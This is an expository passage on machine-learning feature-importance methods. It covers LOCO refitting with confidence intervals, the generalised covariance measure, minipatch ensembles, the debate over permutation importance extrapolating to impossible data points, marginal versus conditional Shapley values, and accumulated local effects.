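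## Refitting the model without a feature, from 2016

Long before 2016, statisticians compared regressions with and without a variable by measuring how far $R^2$, the share of variance explained, fell when they dropped it. For yes-or-no outcomes they could compare the deviance, a measure of poor fit. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, note that such comparisons are easy to interpret but can mislead when the regression is too simple for the data. LOCO, which appeared in a journal in 2018, extends the practice to any learning algorithm and adds confidence intervals and tests.

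### Fitting twice and comparing the errors

To score feature $j$, Lei and colleagues do the following:

1. Split the cases at random into two halves.
2. Train a model on the first half with all the features.
3. Delete feature $j$ and train again on the same half.
4. For each case in the second half, subtract the first model's absolute error from the second model's.

The third step repeats the whole training procedure, including any tuning or feature selection. The second model may therefore use quite different features from the first, as Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*.

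Suppose the bank predicts what percentage of a loan each applicant will repay. The table shows five applicants from the second half of the data.

| Applicant | Repaid | Prediction with debt | Prediction without debt | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| B | 80 | 85 | 88 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| D | 90 | 85 | 88 | −3 |
| E | 70 | 75 | 76 | 1 |

The mean excess error is 9.2 points, mostly because of C, and the median is 3.

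### Intervals and tests for the whole dataset

For the mean, Lei and colleagues use an ordinary normal confidence interval:

$$\hat\theta_j \pm z\,\frac{s_j}{\sqrt{n/2}}$$

$\hat\theta_j$ is the mean excess error, $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the excess error across the test cases, $n$ is the total number of cases, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval needs a fairly large test half, but its accuracy for any one feature doesn't depend on how many others there are. Rinaldo and colleagues found that when a regression has many features, the normal approximation is very good for LOCO scores but very poor for the regression coefficients.

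The median is less sensitive to cases like C. A sign test counts how often the error rose. If it rose for 15 of 20 applicants, the p-value is 2.1%, because a median of zero would produce 15 or more rises only that often. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative sizes of the changes, but assumes that they are symmetric around the median. Neither test requires a large sample. But the median can miss a feature that strongly affects the predictions for only a few people. If debt affected the predictions only for the most indebted tenth of applicants, the median could be close to zero while the mean was clearly positive.

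To correct for multiple testing, Lei and colleagues divide the significance level by the number of features tested. An R package from the machine-learning software group mlr-org offers these tests for LOCO. It uses the Wilcoxon test by default and corrects for multiple testing only if the user asks.

### Intervals for a single case

Lei and colleagues also use *conformal prediction bands* to produce intervals for single cases. A conformal band gives each case a range of outcomes that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This holds for any model and any data distribution, as long as the cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. The simplest method is to measure the model's errors on held-out cases and make the band just wide enough to cover about 90% of them.

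The interval for a case is the range of excess errors across all outcomes in the band. Suppose the model predicts that an applicant will repay 85% of a loan, the band runs from 75% to 95%, and the model without debt predicts 60%. The excess error would be 5 points if the applicant repaid 75%, and 25 points if they repaid 85% or more, so the interval is 5 to 25. If the model without debt had predicted 70%, the interval would be −5 to 15. With a symmetric band, the interval lies entirely above zero only if the two predictions differ by more than the full width of the band.

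This works for a new applicant whose loan has not yet ended, because the band replaces the unknown outcome. It also needs no correction for multiple testing, because the intervals for all the features are correct at once if the true outcome is in the band. The 90% coverage is an average over applicants, though, and may be lower for some kinds of applicant.

### The two demonstrations

In the first demonstration, Lei and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with six features. Feature 1 affected the outcome only when it was negative, feature 2 across its whole range, and feature 3 only when it was positive. The other three had no effect. Many of the 90% intervals for features 1 to 3 lay entirely above zero in the parts of the range where the feature had a substantial effect. All the intervals for features 4 to 6 contained zero.

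The second demonstration had 200 cases and 500 features, only five of which affected the outcome. Lei and colleagues used the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. On the first 100 cases, the lasso selected 17 features: the five real ones and 12 irrelevant ones. They refitted it 17 times, leaving out one selected feature each time, and used the other 100 cases to compute Wilcoxon intervals for the median. Each interval had a confidence level of about 99.4%, so that the joint level for all 17 was 90%. The intervals for the five real features were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were close to zero.

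These results show that LOCO can filter out irrelevant features that a selection method has kept. It can't recover a real feature that the selection missed, because it computes intervals only for the selected features. *LOCO* (Tibshirani, 2018), a talk by one of the method's inventors, shows a similar simulation with several algorithms. With a random forest, the 20 features tested included only three of the five real ones.

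Lei and colleagues drew the features independently in both demonstrations, so neither tests the effect of correlation. Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, also simulated 200 cases and 500 features with a sparse linear model, but made the features correlated. The LOCO scores from data splitting could hardly distinguish half of the real features from noise. Liu and Zheng suggest this may be because splitting leaves less data and because LOCO gives correlated features low scores.

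### A score for the learning procedure

Because the second model can learn to get the missing information from other features, LOCO describes what a learning procedure can do with the data, not how one trained model uses a feature. (Retraining after shuffling the column, instead of deleting it, gives a closely related score.)

A linear model shows how this happens. Suppose the outcome is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, and both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Without $X_1$, the regression raises the coefficient of $X_2$ from 1 to 1.9, because each unit of $X_2$ now also stands for 0.9 units of $X_1$. According to a formula in Zheng and Raskutti (2025), in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, the expected LOCO score under squared error is

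$$\beta_j^2 \, \mathbb{E}\left[(X_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\right]$$

or the squared coefficient times the variance that the other features can't predict. Here that is 0.19, the same reduction that Zhu and Apley found in conditional permutation importance. Later versions of LOCO adjust for the correlation.

Like a conditional score, LOCO is therefore more useful to a bank deciding whether to keep collecting debt figures than to an applicant asking why they were refused. If the bank stopped collecting the figures, it would presumably retrain its model, and LOCO measures how much worse the retrained model would be.

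Tibshirani adds that results depend on the algorithm and on how much data is used for training and for testing. The score also has no natural scale, but dividing it by a measure of the outcome's spread fixes this. The dependence on the split is harder to remove. Another random split would produce two other models, and feature $j$ might matter more or less to them. Lei and colleagues' interval therefore covers the feature's importance to the models trained on one particular half of the data, not its average importance over all possible halves. Averaging over many splits doesn't obviously help, because each interval estimates a different quantity. In 2018, Tibshirani said it was an open problem to make inferences about the average without assumptions on the data.

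### When the true importance is zero

Williamson and colleagues avoid the dependence on particular models by changing the definition. Their importance is

$$\psi_j = V(f_0) - V(f_{0,-j})$$

where $V$ is a measure of predictive performance, such as $R^2$ or classification accuracy, $f_0$ is the best possible prediction function, and $f_{0,-j}$ is the best one that ignores feature $j$. This describes the population and not any algorithm. (With a logarithmic loss, it is closely linked to conditional mutual information, a quantity from information theory.) It can't be negative, since the best function is free to ignore a useless feature. LOCO scores can be negative, because a useless feature may make a trained model worse.

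Nobody knows the best functions, so Williamson and colleagues approximate them with flexible learning algorithms. They divide the data into several parts, train on all but one, measure performance on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. Performance is highest at $f_0$, so small errors in the trained model lower it only very slightly, just as a small step from the top of a smooth hill hardly changes one's height. Under certain conditions, including that the trained models approach the best ones fast enough, the estimate follows a normal distribution in large samples.

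This fails when the true importance is zero, because the estimate and its standard error shrink towards zero together. Depending on which shrinks faster, a test may produce too many false positives or almost none. *Semi-knockoffs* gives the same reason for doubting the t-tests used with conditional importance. The failure is awkward because zero is the value people most often want to test.

Williamson and colleagues address this by estimating the two performances on separate groups of cases. Each estimate then has its own sampling error, and these errors don't cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so the difference is approximately normal even if the feature is useless.

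Testing the two models on separate data reduces statistical power. Suppose a loan model classifies 83% of 1,000 test applicants correctly, and the model refitted without debt classifies 80% correctly. Only the full model is right on 40 applicants, and only the refitted model is right on 10. When both models are tested on the same applicants, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 0.7 points, which is strong evidence that debt helps. With 500 separate applicants for each model and the same accuracies, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

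Williamson and colleagues also suggest testing whether the importance exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. In a large enough sample, even a trivial importance will be significantly greater than zero.

### LOCO and the generalised covariance measure

The *generalised covariance measure* (GCM), which Shah and Peters introduced, is another way besides LOCO to test whether a feature adds anything to the others. To test debt, it uses one regression to predict each applicant's debt from their other features and a second to predict repayment from those same features. It then multiplies the two prediction errors for each applicant and averages the products. If people who owe more than expected also tend to repay less than expected, the average will be negative. If debt adds nothing, the average should be close to zero.

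Zheng and Raskutti compared the two methods by *relative variability*, the standard deviation of a score divided by its expected value. They proved that GCM is always more precise in a linear model with noise. For two normal features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, its relative efficiency for feature 1 is

$$\frac{4\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\beta_1^2 + 2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\beta_1^2 + 2(1-\rho^2)}$$

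With a coefficient and noise variance of 1 and no correlation, LOCO would need twice as many cases as GCM for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.9, it would need about 3.2 times as many, and it never needs more than 4 times as many. GCM's advantage is greatest for weak effects in noisy data.

For non-linear effects, the result requires the feature and its effect to be sufficiently correlated. If $Y = X^2$ plus noise, and $X$ is symmetric around zero, large positive and large negative values of $X$ both raise $Y$. The products of the errors then cancel out, so GCM is zero even though $X$ strongly affects $Y$. LOCO would detect this effect, because removing $X$ would make the predictions worse.

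Zheng and Raskutti also ran simulations using boosted decision trees, with 1,000 cases and 20 features, eight of which affected the outcome. In the non-linear model without interactions, GCM detected more of the relevant features than LOCO where the correlation condition held. The condition did not hold for the feature with a quadratic effect or the one with a cosine effect. LOCO took about half as long, because it trains $d + 1$ models (21 here) while GCM trains $2d$ (40). Neither method found many of the relevant features when they acted mainly through interactions.

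Another simulation included a useless feature whose correlation with a real one ranged from 0 to 0.9. GCM found the real feature at every level, while LOCO was more sensitive to the correlation and made more false discoveries. As the correlation increases, the real feature contains less unique information, so its LOCO score is harder to distinguish from noise.

### Getting the scores without refitting

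Several shortcuts avoid retraining the model for every feature. *Lazy-VI* trains a neural network once and approximates each refit with a penalised linear regression, which estimates how the network's parameters would change if the feature were replaced by its mean. Zheng and Raskutti show that under suitable conditions its scores have the same variance as LOCO's in large samples. The method relies on gradients, so it doesn't work with random forests. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) applies it to yes-or-no outcomes.

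Cao, Gregory and Wang (2020), in *High-Dimensional Inference Based on the Leave-One-Covariate-Out LASSO Path*, refit the model without splitting the data. They track how the lasso's coefficients change as the penalty increases, do the same without feature $j$, and measure the area between the two sets of curves. To get a p-value, they generate artificial outcomes by resampling the regression's errors and recompute the area many times. The method applies only to linear models and measures the change in coefficients rather than in prediction error.

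*Minipatches* avoid both splitting and refitting. Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, train thousands of small models, each on a random subset of the cases and a random subset of the features, and average their predictions. The scores then follow from four steps:

1. For case $i$, average the predictions of all the models that did not train on that case.
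2. Average again, using only the models that also did not train on feature $j$.
3. Subtract the error of the first average from the error of the second.
4. Repeat this for every case, and compute the mean and a confidence interval.

In their simulations with 500 cases and 200 features, they trained 10,000 models, each on about 22 cases and 14 features. For any given case and feature, around 8,900 of these models had used neither, so they did not need to train more models. They used every case for both training and testing.

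With random forests, splitting and refitting took 739 seconds to score all the features, while minipatches of decision trees took 24 seconds. With ridge regression, which is quick to fit, the two methods took 24 and 21 seconds. GCM with random forests took 1,570 seconds, roughly twice as long as LOCO with refitting, as expected from the number of models it fits.

Gan and colleagues also checked how well each method picked out the real features. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of selected features that are real with the share of real features selected. A perfect selection scores 1.

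| Data | Learning algorithm | Minipatch LOCO | LOCO with splitting | Williamson and colleagues | GCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, independent | Random forest | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Linear, independent | Ridge | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Linear, independent | Support vector machine | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Linear, correlated | Random forest | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
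| Linear, correlated | Ridge | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Linear, correlated | Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Non-linear | Random forest | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Non-linear | Ridge | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Non-linear | Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

Minipatches did best or nearly best on the linear data but had no consistent advantage on the non-linear data. The zeros for Williamson and colleagues' test are probably due to its loss of power, which correcting for 200 tests makes worse. GCM did worse than LOCO with ridge regression on independent linear data, despite being more efficient in theory. Zheng and Raskutti's theorem concerns large samples, and 500 cases with 200 features may not be enough for it to apply.

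Minipatches also reduce the problem of one correlated feature masking another's importance. In these simulations, a model that contains one of two correlated features lacks the other about 93% of the time, so the value of each can be measured separately. This also creates false positives. When a useless feature had a correlation of 0.5 with a real one, minipatch LOCO labeled it significant more often than the intended 10% of the time, because the useless feature did help many of the small models that lacked the real one.

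The scores also have a different meaning from ordinary LOCO scores. For a linear model with independent features, Gan and colleagues show that when each model uses a small fraction $\gamma$ of the features, the score is approximately

$$2\gamma\left(\beta_j^2 - \text{the average of the other squared coefficients}\right)$$

A feature that affects the outcome can therefore have a negative score if its effect is weaker than average. If all the features had equally strong effects, they would all score close to zero, whereas ordinary LOCO would give each a clearly positive score. Gan and colleagues mostly have in mind data where few features affect the outcome, so the average is small.

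The zero-importance problem affects minipatches too. To address it, Gan and colleagues add a small constant to the standard error, which widens the interval slightly. The constant's form comes from theory, but one factor in it has to come from experiments. They note that Rinaldo and colleagues had instead added random noise to each excess error.

Another weakness is that most of the small models may contain no useful feature. If five of 500 features matter and each model uses 22, about 80% of the models will have none of the five. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) therefore trains the ensemble in rounds and chooses features with high LOCO scores more often in the next round. In simulations with 200 cases, this greatly improved the predictions, and more with 500 features than with 50. Using the same data to choose and score features could invalidate the intervals, but Cheng and Zheng prove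 that the intervals remain valid in large samples if the small models' predictions are bounded and the ensemble's settings meet certain conditions.

Liu and Zheng use the same kind of sampling to select features. They cap each feature's chance of inclusion at 80% and keep the features whose chance ends above 40%. These probabilities separated real features from noise more clearly than the LOCO scores did, and they don't require a new threshold for each dataset.

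These minipatch scores apply only to the ensemble that produced them. A bank that wants LOCO scores for the model it already uses still has to retrain that model once for each feature, leaving that feature out.

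## The dispute over impossible data points, from 2019

Suppose a medical model uses a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. Permutation importance shuffles the pregnancy column, so the model has to make predictions for pregnant men. It will output a number, but nothing in the training data shows whether that number is reasonable. Making predictions for combinations of features unlike any in the training data is called *extrapolation*.

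The example comes from Hooker and Mentch, who argued in 2019 that extrapolation caused much of the inflation in correlated features' scores in earlier simulations. They advised against using permutation importance when features depend on each other.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the final, 2021 journal version of Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), distinguishes the extrapolation problem from an older complaint. The older complaint is that shuffling treats correlated features as if one could change without the other, which may be unrealistic. This applies even to a perfect model, and whether it matters depends on the purpose of the score. Extrapolation adds a separate error, because a trained model can be badly wrong about the shuffled cases. The score is then a biased estimate of the one the true relationship would give.

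### Ten features with known effects

Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome equal to a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, feature 6 had a weight of zero, and features 7 to 10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Every feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a good ranking should follow the weights. The features were independent, except that features 1 and 2 had a correlation of about 0.9 in one version of the data.

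They trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression on 2,000 cases, then ranked the features by permutation importance. All three rankings matched the weights when there was no correlation. With the correlation, the forest and the network ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, which have the same weight, and often above feature 9, which has a larger one. The linear regression still ranked every feature correctly, so the correlation distorted the rankings only for the two flexible models.

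In another version, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weights of features 1 and 2 to 0.8 and varied the sample from 100 to 5,000 cases. Larger samples eliminated the inflation when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

Inflated scores can lead people to choose worse features. Some researchers repeatedly drop the feature with the lowest score and retrain the model. Hooker and colleagues point out that this could keep two correlated features, even though each adds little to the other, and discard features that predict more.

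### How forests and networks extrapolate

To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch used a simpler simulation of 200 cases. The outcome was feature 1 plus noise, and feature 2 had no effect but was strongly correlated with feature 1. On a plot of the two features, the cases lie close to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Shuffling feature 2 scatters them over the whole square, including two corners that contained almost no training cases.

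Suppose shuffling changes feature 2 from 0.1 to 0.9 for a case at (0.1, 0.1). The correct prediction is still 0.1. But a tree has no training cases near (0.1, 0.9), so the final group containing this point must include training cases from some part of the diagonal. If the tree formed the group by splitting on feature 1, the group contains cases near (0.1, 0.1), and the tree predicts about 0.1. If it split on feature 2, which predicts the outcome almost as well in the training data, the group contains cases near (0.9, 0.9), and the tree predicts about 0.9. A forest with equal numbers of both kinds of tree would predict 0.5, so the error rises and feature 2 looks important.

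This explains how a useless feature gets credit, but not why features 1 and 2 both scored too highly in the larger simulation, where both had real effects. Hooker and Mentch suggest that two correlated features have a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often.

Neural networks extrapolate differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data from the simpler simulation, the predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the diagonal. Squared error penalizes misses in either direction, so predictions in a corner that are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.3 add 0.09 to the expected squared error there. Permutation importance attributes this added error to the shuffled feature. Hooker and Mentch compare the networks to high-degree polynomials, which can swing wildly outside the range of the data.

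An obvious reply to the forest example is that the forest does use feature 2, since its prediction changes when feature 2 changes. The score therefore describes the forest correctly, even though it misrepresents the process that produced the data. Hooker and colleagues accept this distinction, but they want to learn about the underlying relationship. They contrast this aim with a "model audit", which takes the trained model as given and only summarises its behaviour.

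### Two theorems about linear models

Hooker and Mentch prove two results for a linear regression fitted by least squares, which show exactly what each kind of score measures. Let $\beta_j$ be the coefficient of feature $j$, and let the score be the average rise in squared error. The expected permutation importance is

$$2\beta_j^2 \operatorname{Var}(X_j)$$

To see why, suppose the shuffle replaces the value $x_j$ with another case's value, $x'_j$. The prediction then changes by $\beta_j(x'_j - x_j)$. If the original error was $e$, the squared error rises by

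$$\left(e - \beta_j(x'_j - x_j)\right)^2 - e^2 = \beta_j^2(x'_j - x_j)^2 - 2e\beta_j(x'_j - x_j)$$

The last term averages to zero because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every feature. The average of $(x'_j - x_j)^2$ over all shuffles is twice the variance of $x_j$. The correlations between features do not enter the calculation, which is why the linear regression ranked the ten features correctly.

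The second theorem covers conditional removal and refitting. Assume that the features depend on each other linearly, and divide $X_j$ into the part that the other features can predict and a remainder, $\delta_j$. In large samples, the expected scores are approximately

$$\text{conditional removal: } 2\beta_j^2 \operatorname{Var}(\delta_j), \qquad \text{refitting: } \beta_j^2 \operatorname{Var}(\delta_j)$$

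Conditional removal keeps the predictable part of the feature and replaces only the remainder, $\delta_j$, with another one, so the same derivation applies with $\delta_j$ in place of $X_j$. The refitting score matches Zheng and Raskutti's formula for LOCO, because the refitted model lacks only $\beta_j\delta_j$. The conditional score is twice as large, because a wrong remainder adds more error than a missing one, but the ranking of features is the same.

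In the ten-feature simulation, the remainder of feature 1 has about a fifth of the feature's variance. Features 1 and 2 should therefore score about a fifth as much as feature 3, which puts them below feature 7, although feature 7 has only half their weight. Hooker and Mentch call this the *compensation effect*. In their simulations, the conditional and refitting methods agreed on the order of the features for all three kinds of model, so these scores depended much less on how a model extrapolates. But if the aim is to recover the weights, the new ranking is also wrong, because it places the correlated pair too low instead of too high.

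Dividing each score by the share of that feature's variance that the other features leave unexplained would correct for the effect, but the correction is exact only for linear models. Hooker and Mentch consider it more reliable to remove pairs of features together and retrain. In the earlier example of two features with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, refitting without one of them raised the expected squared error by only 0.19. Refitting without both raises it by 3.8, a difference that can't be seen from single-feature scores.

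### Shuffling and then retraining

The final version's subtitle states that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The extra model can either generate realistic replacement values or make predictions without the feature.

Mentch and Hooker had already proposed a method of the second kind in 2016, called *permute-and-relearn*. It shuffles a column, trains a new model on the shuffled data and measures how much the error rises. The shuffled column is useless for prediction, so the new model learns not to rely on it. The method resembles LOCO, but it keeps the number of features the same, which makes the two models easier to compare statistically.

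Even this can go wrong when the signal is weak, because adding a shuffled feature can then improve a model's predictions, as Mentch and Zhou found in 2020. Hooker and colleagues therefore consider it best to combine the two approaches by drawing replacement values that fit the other features and then training a new model on them. They call this *condition-and-relearn*, and it takes the most work.

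Hooker and Mentch tried permute-and-relearn with a random forest that predicted the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary out-of-bag permutation but low under permute-and-relearn. Someone choosing features by the ordinary score might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

This example shows that the choice of method matters in practice, but not that the ordinary score was wrong, because nobody knows the true importance of temperature. Extrapolation could have inflated temperature's ordinary score, but the compensation effect would lower its score after retraining even if the forest extrapolated perfectly.

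### Inputs as causes of the output

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal removal in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relationships in the world outside, and that one should therefore measure an input's effect by intervening on it.

Imagine a clerk who types an applicant's details into the bank's program. If the clerk types a different income, the debt field stays as it was, even though people with higher incomes usually have larger debts. Janzing and colleagues separate the applicant's true features from the inputs that the program receives in just this way. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causality, $do(\cdot)$ means setting a variable by hand. For the removal of one feature, their result is

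$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_{-i} = x_{-i})\right] = \mathbb{E}_{X_i \sim p(X_i)}\left[f(x_{-i}, X_i)\right]$$

The right-hand side is marginal removal. Setting the other inputs by hand breaks their relationship with feature $i$, so feature $i$ keeps its overall distribution.

Janzing and colleagues mainly criticized the theory behind SHAP, a popular program for computing Shapley values. SHAP's inventors had defined removal as conditional and used marginal removal as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that marginal removal was the correct choice and that attempts to improve on it were a mistake.

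They give an example with two features that are always equal and are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1. The model is $f(x) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. The table gives the scores when both features are 1.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ (used) | Score of $x_2$ (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal of one feature | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional removal of one feature | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value with marginal removal | 0.50 | 0 |
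| Shapley value with conditional removal | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional Shapley value assigns credit to $x_2$, which the model never uses, because the calculation includes the case where only $x_2$ is known. In that case, knowing that $x_2$ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Conditional removal of one feature assigns $x_2$ zero, since replacing a value that the model ignores never changes the prediction. However, it also assigns zero to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, because $x_1$ can always be inferred from $x_2$.

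The same two features also show a weakness of marginal removal. A second model might output $x_1$ when the features agree and 10 when they differ. Since they always agree, the two models make identical predictions for every real case, and no amount of training data could distinguish them. Yet marginal removal now gives each feature a score of −4.5, because half of the replacement values create a combination that never occurs. The conditional scores don't change. These marginal scores correctly reflect what the second model would do with impossible inputs, which hardly matters unless someone might feed it such inputs.

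Janzing and colleagues also compared the two kinds of Shapley value on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of human activity. They took $\beta_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct score, and the marginal scores came much closer to it. But for a linear model, this formula is the marginal score, apart from sampling error, so the result was almost guaranteed. Anyone who rejects marginal removal would also reject this formula as the correct score.

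### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right kind of removal depends on its purpose. Marginal removal suits explaining a particular model, while conditional removal suits using the model to learn about the world. They, too, worked with Shapley values, so their results only partly apply to single-feature removal.

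They first trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal Shapley values gave BMI no credit. Conditional Shapley values gave it some, because BMI is correlated with features that the model uses. The conditional values also gave the other features lower scores.

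Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes some who welcome credit for such indirect influence and others who find it paradoxical. Such credit could help detect bias, for instance if a bank removes a sensitive feature from its model but keeps others that reveal it. Chen and colleagues add that one can also look for these proxies by simply checking the correlations.

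Their example of being true to the model is a loan application. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

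This test also favours marginal removal by design. For a model that is linear in the log-odds, the marginal score is exactly the change in log-odds from setting the feature to its average. Still, the argument behind the test is sound, since changing an input that the model ignores won't help an applicant. The conclusion applies directly to single-feature removal, because the marginal Shapley value and the marginal single-feature score are the same for this kind of linear model.

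Chen and colleagues illustrated being true to the data with gene-activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it can easily keep the wrong one. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit across the group, and ranking genes by these values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal Shapley values.

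Conditional removal of one gene at a time would not have this advantage. A gene the lasso ignored would score zero, and a gene it used would score much lower because of its correlated neighbours. Single-feature conditional scores are true to the data in a narrower sense, because they measure what a feature adds to the others.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a similar regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and used marginal Shapley values. This recovered the genes about as well as the conditional scores did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

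### Testing whether the model extrapolates

Conditional scores and retraining take time, so it would help to know when ordinary permutation importance is good enough. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for random forests:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one feature, and run the altered cases through the forest.
3. For each case, measure the average distance to the training cases that share its final group in each tree.
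4. Do the same after shuffling the random column.
5. Compare the two distances for each case, and test whether they differ on average.

The random column is independent of everything else, so shuffling it creates no impossible combinations. If shuffling a real feature puts the cases much farther from the training cases behind their predictions, the forest is probably extrapolating. To get a p-value, the test randomly swaps the two distances within each pair many times and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as extreme as the original difference.

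Foote and Krizanc tried this on simulated data with 500 cases and eight features of equal weight. When two features had a correlation of 0.75, their p-values were at most about 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Checking correlations would have missed it, because the two are uncorrelated even though each almost determines the other. The test was less decisive for features with a correlation of 0.25, whose ordinary scores were only slightly higher than their conditional ones.

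In another simulation, six of the eight features belonged to correlated groups. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, while conditional permutation importance ranked them first. On a dataset of 178 Italian wines, the features with the largest gaps between the two scores, such as alcohol and colour intensity, had the lowest p-values.

Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the truth, which is questionable. Hooker and Mentch proved that the ordinary score of a correlated feature exceeds its conditional score even in a linear model with no extrapolation error. With two features and a correlation of 0.75, the ordinary score is about 2.3 times as large. Part of the gap in these experiments therefore arises because the two scores measure different things. The test doesn't depend on the conditional score, but it detects only that the shuffled cases are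 far from the training cases, not that the predictions for them are wrong.

It also breaks down when there are many features, because distances between cases then become more alike. In simulations with up to 250 features, the p-values of correlated features rose as features were added, whichever measure of distance Foote and Krizanc used. They suggest combining the features into a few groups first. For a prostate cancer dataset, they reduced 630 genes to seven weighted combinations. The three combinations with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional scores, but the evidence was weak because there were only 34 test cases.

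### Small steps instead of replacements

Zhu and Apley want a score that avoids both extrapolation and the compensation effect. Like Janzing and colleagues, they want it to describe a given model. Using *accumulated local effects* (ALE), they move the feature in small steps instead of removing it.

To compute the main effect of feature $j$, one divides its range into intervals that contain about the same number of cases. For each case, one compares the prediction with feature $j$ at the top of its interval with the prediction at the bottom, and leaves the other features alone. The average of these differences within each interval is the local effect, and adding them up from left to right gives a curve:

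$$\hat{g}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k_j(x)} \frac{1}{n_j(k)} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } k} \left[f(z_k, x^{(i)}_{-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x^{(i)}_{-j})\right]$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the ends of interval $k$, $n_j(k)$ is the number of cases in it, and $k_j(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. The feature's importance is the variance of this curve over the data.

Suppose the bank wants the effect of income. An applicant who earns $32,000 might fall in the interval from $30,000 to $35,000, so the model never has to make a prediction for this person with an income of $200,000 and the same small debt. The curve still covers the full range of incomes, because applicants who earn more supply the steps at higher incomes. For a linear model, the result is $\beta_j^2\operatorname{Var}(X_j)$, which ranks the features in the same order as permutation importance, however correlated they are.

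Averaging within each interval can hide interactions. If a higher income raises the prediction for half the applicants in an interval and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the average is zero. Zhu and Apley's main measure, *path ALE*, therefore adds up the individual differences along many paths through the data to produce a collection of curves, and the score is the variance over all of them.

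In their experiments, path ALE and marginal permutation importance ranked the features similarly when the model extrapolated well, and path ALE needed far less computation. When the model extrapolated poorly, path ALE agreed better with reasonable definitions of true importance. With smaller training samples, its results also varied less from one sample to the next.

Small steps are possible only for features that can change by small amounts. In Janzing and colleagues' example, $x_1$ can only change from 0 to 1, and one of those two values always creates an impossible combination. Pregnancy is also a yes-or-no feature, and "yes" is impossible for men.

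Cynthia Rudin, one of the people who developed model reliance, is now also working on alternatives to shuffling. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli, Rudin and colleagues propose a conditional version of model reliance, knockoffs that use a Gaussian transformation, and a restricted form of ALE plots. They report that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation. The conditional version will still show the compensation effect.

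## One formula for all the methods, from 2020

Much of the dispute over extrapolation was about how to remove a feature. Covert and colleagues, who posted *Explaining by Removing* in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2021, treat this as the first of three decisions behind every explanation that works by removal. The second is whether to measure one prediction, the loss on one case, or the loss over a dataset. The third is how to summarise the results, since a model with $d$ features has $2^d$ subsets to test, usually too many to read one by one.

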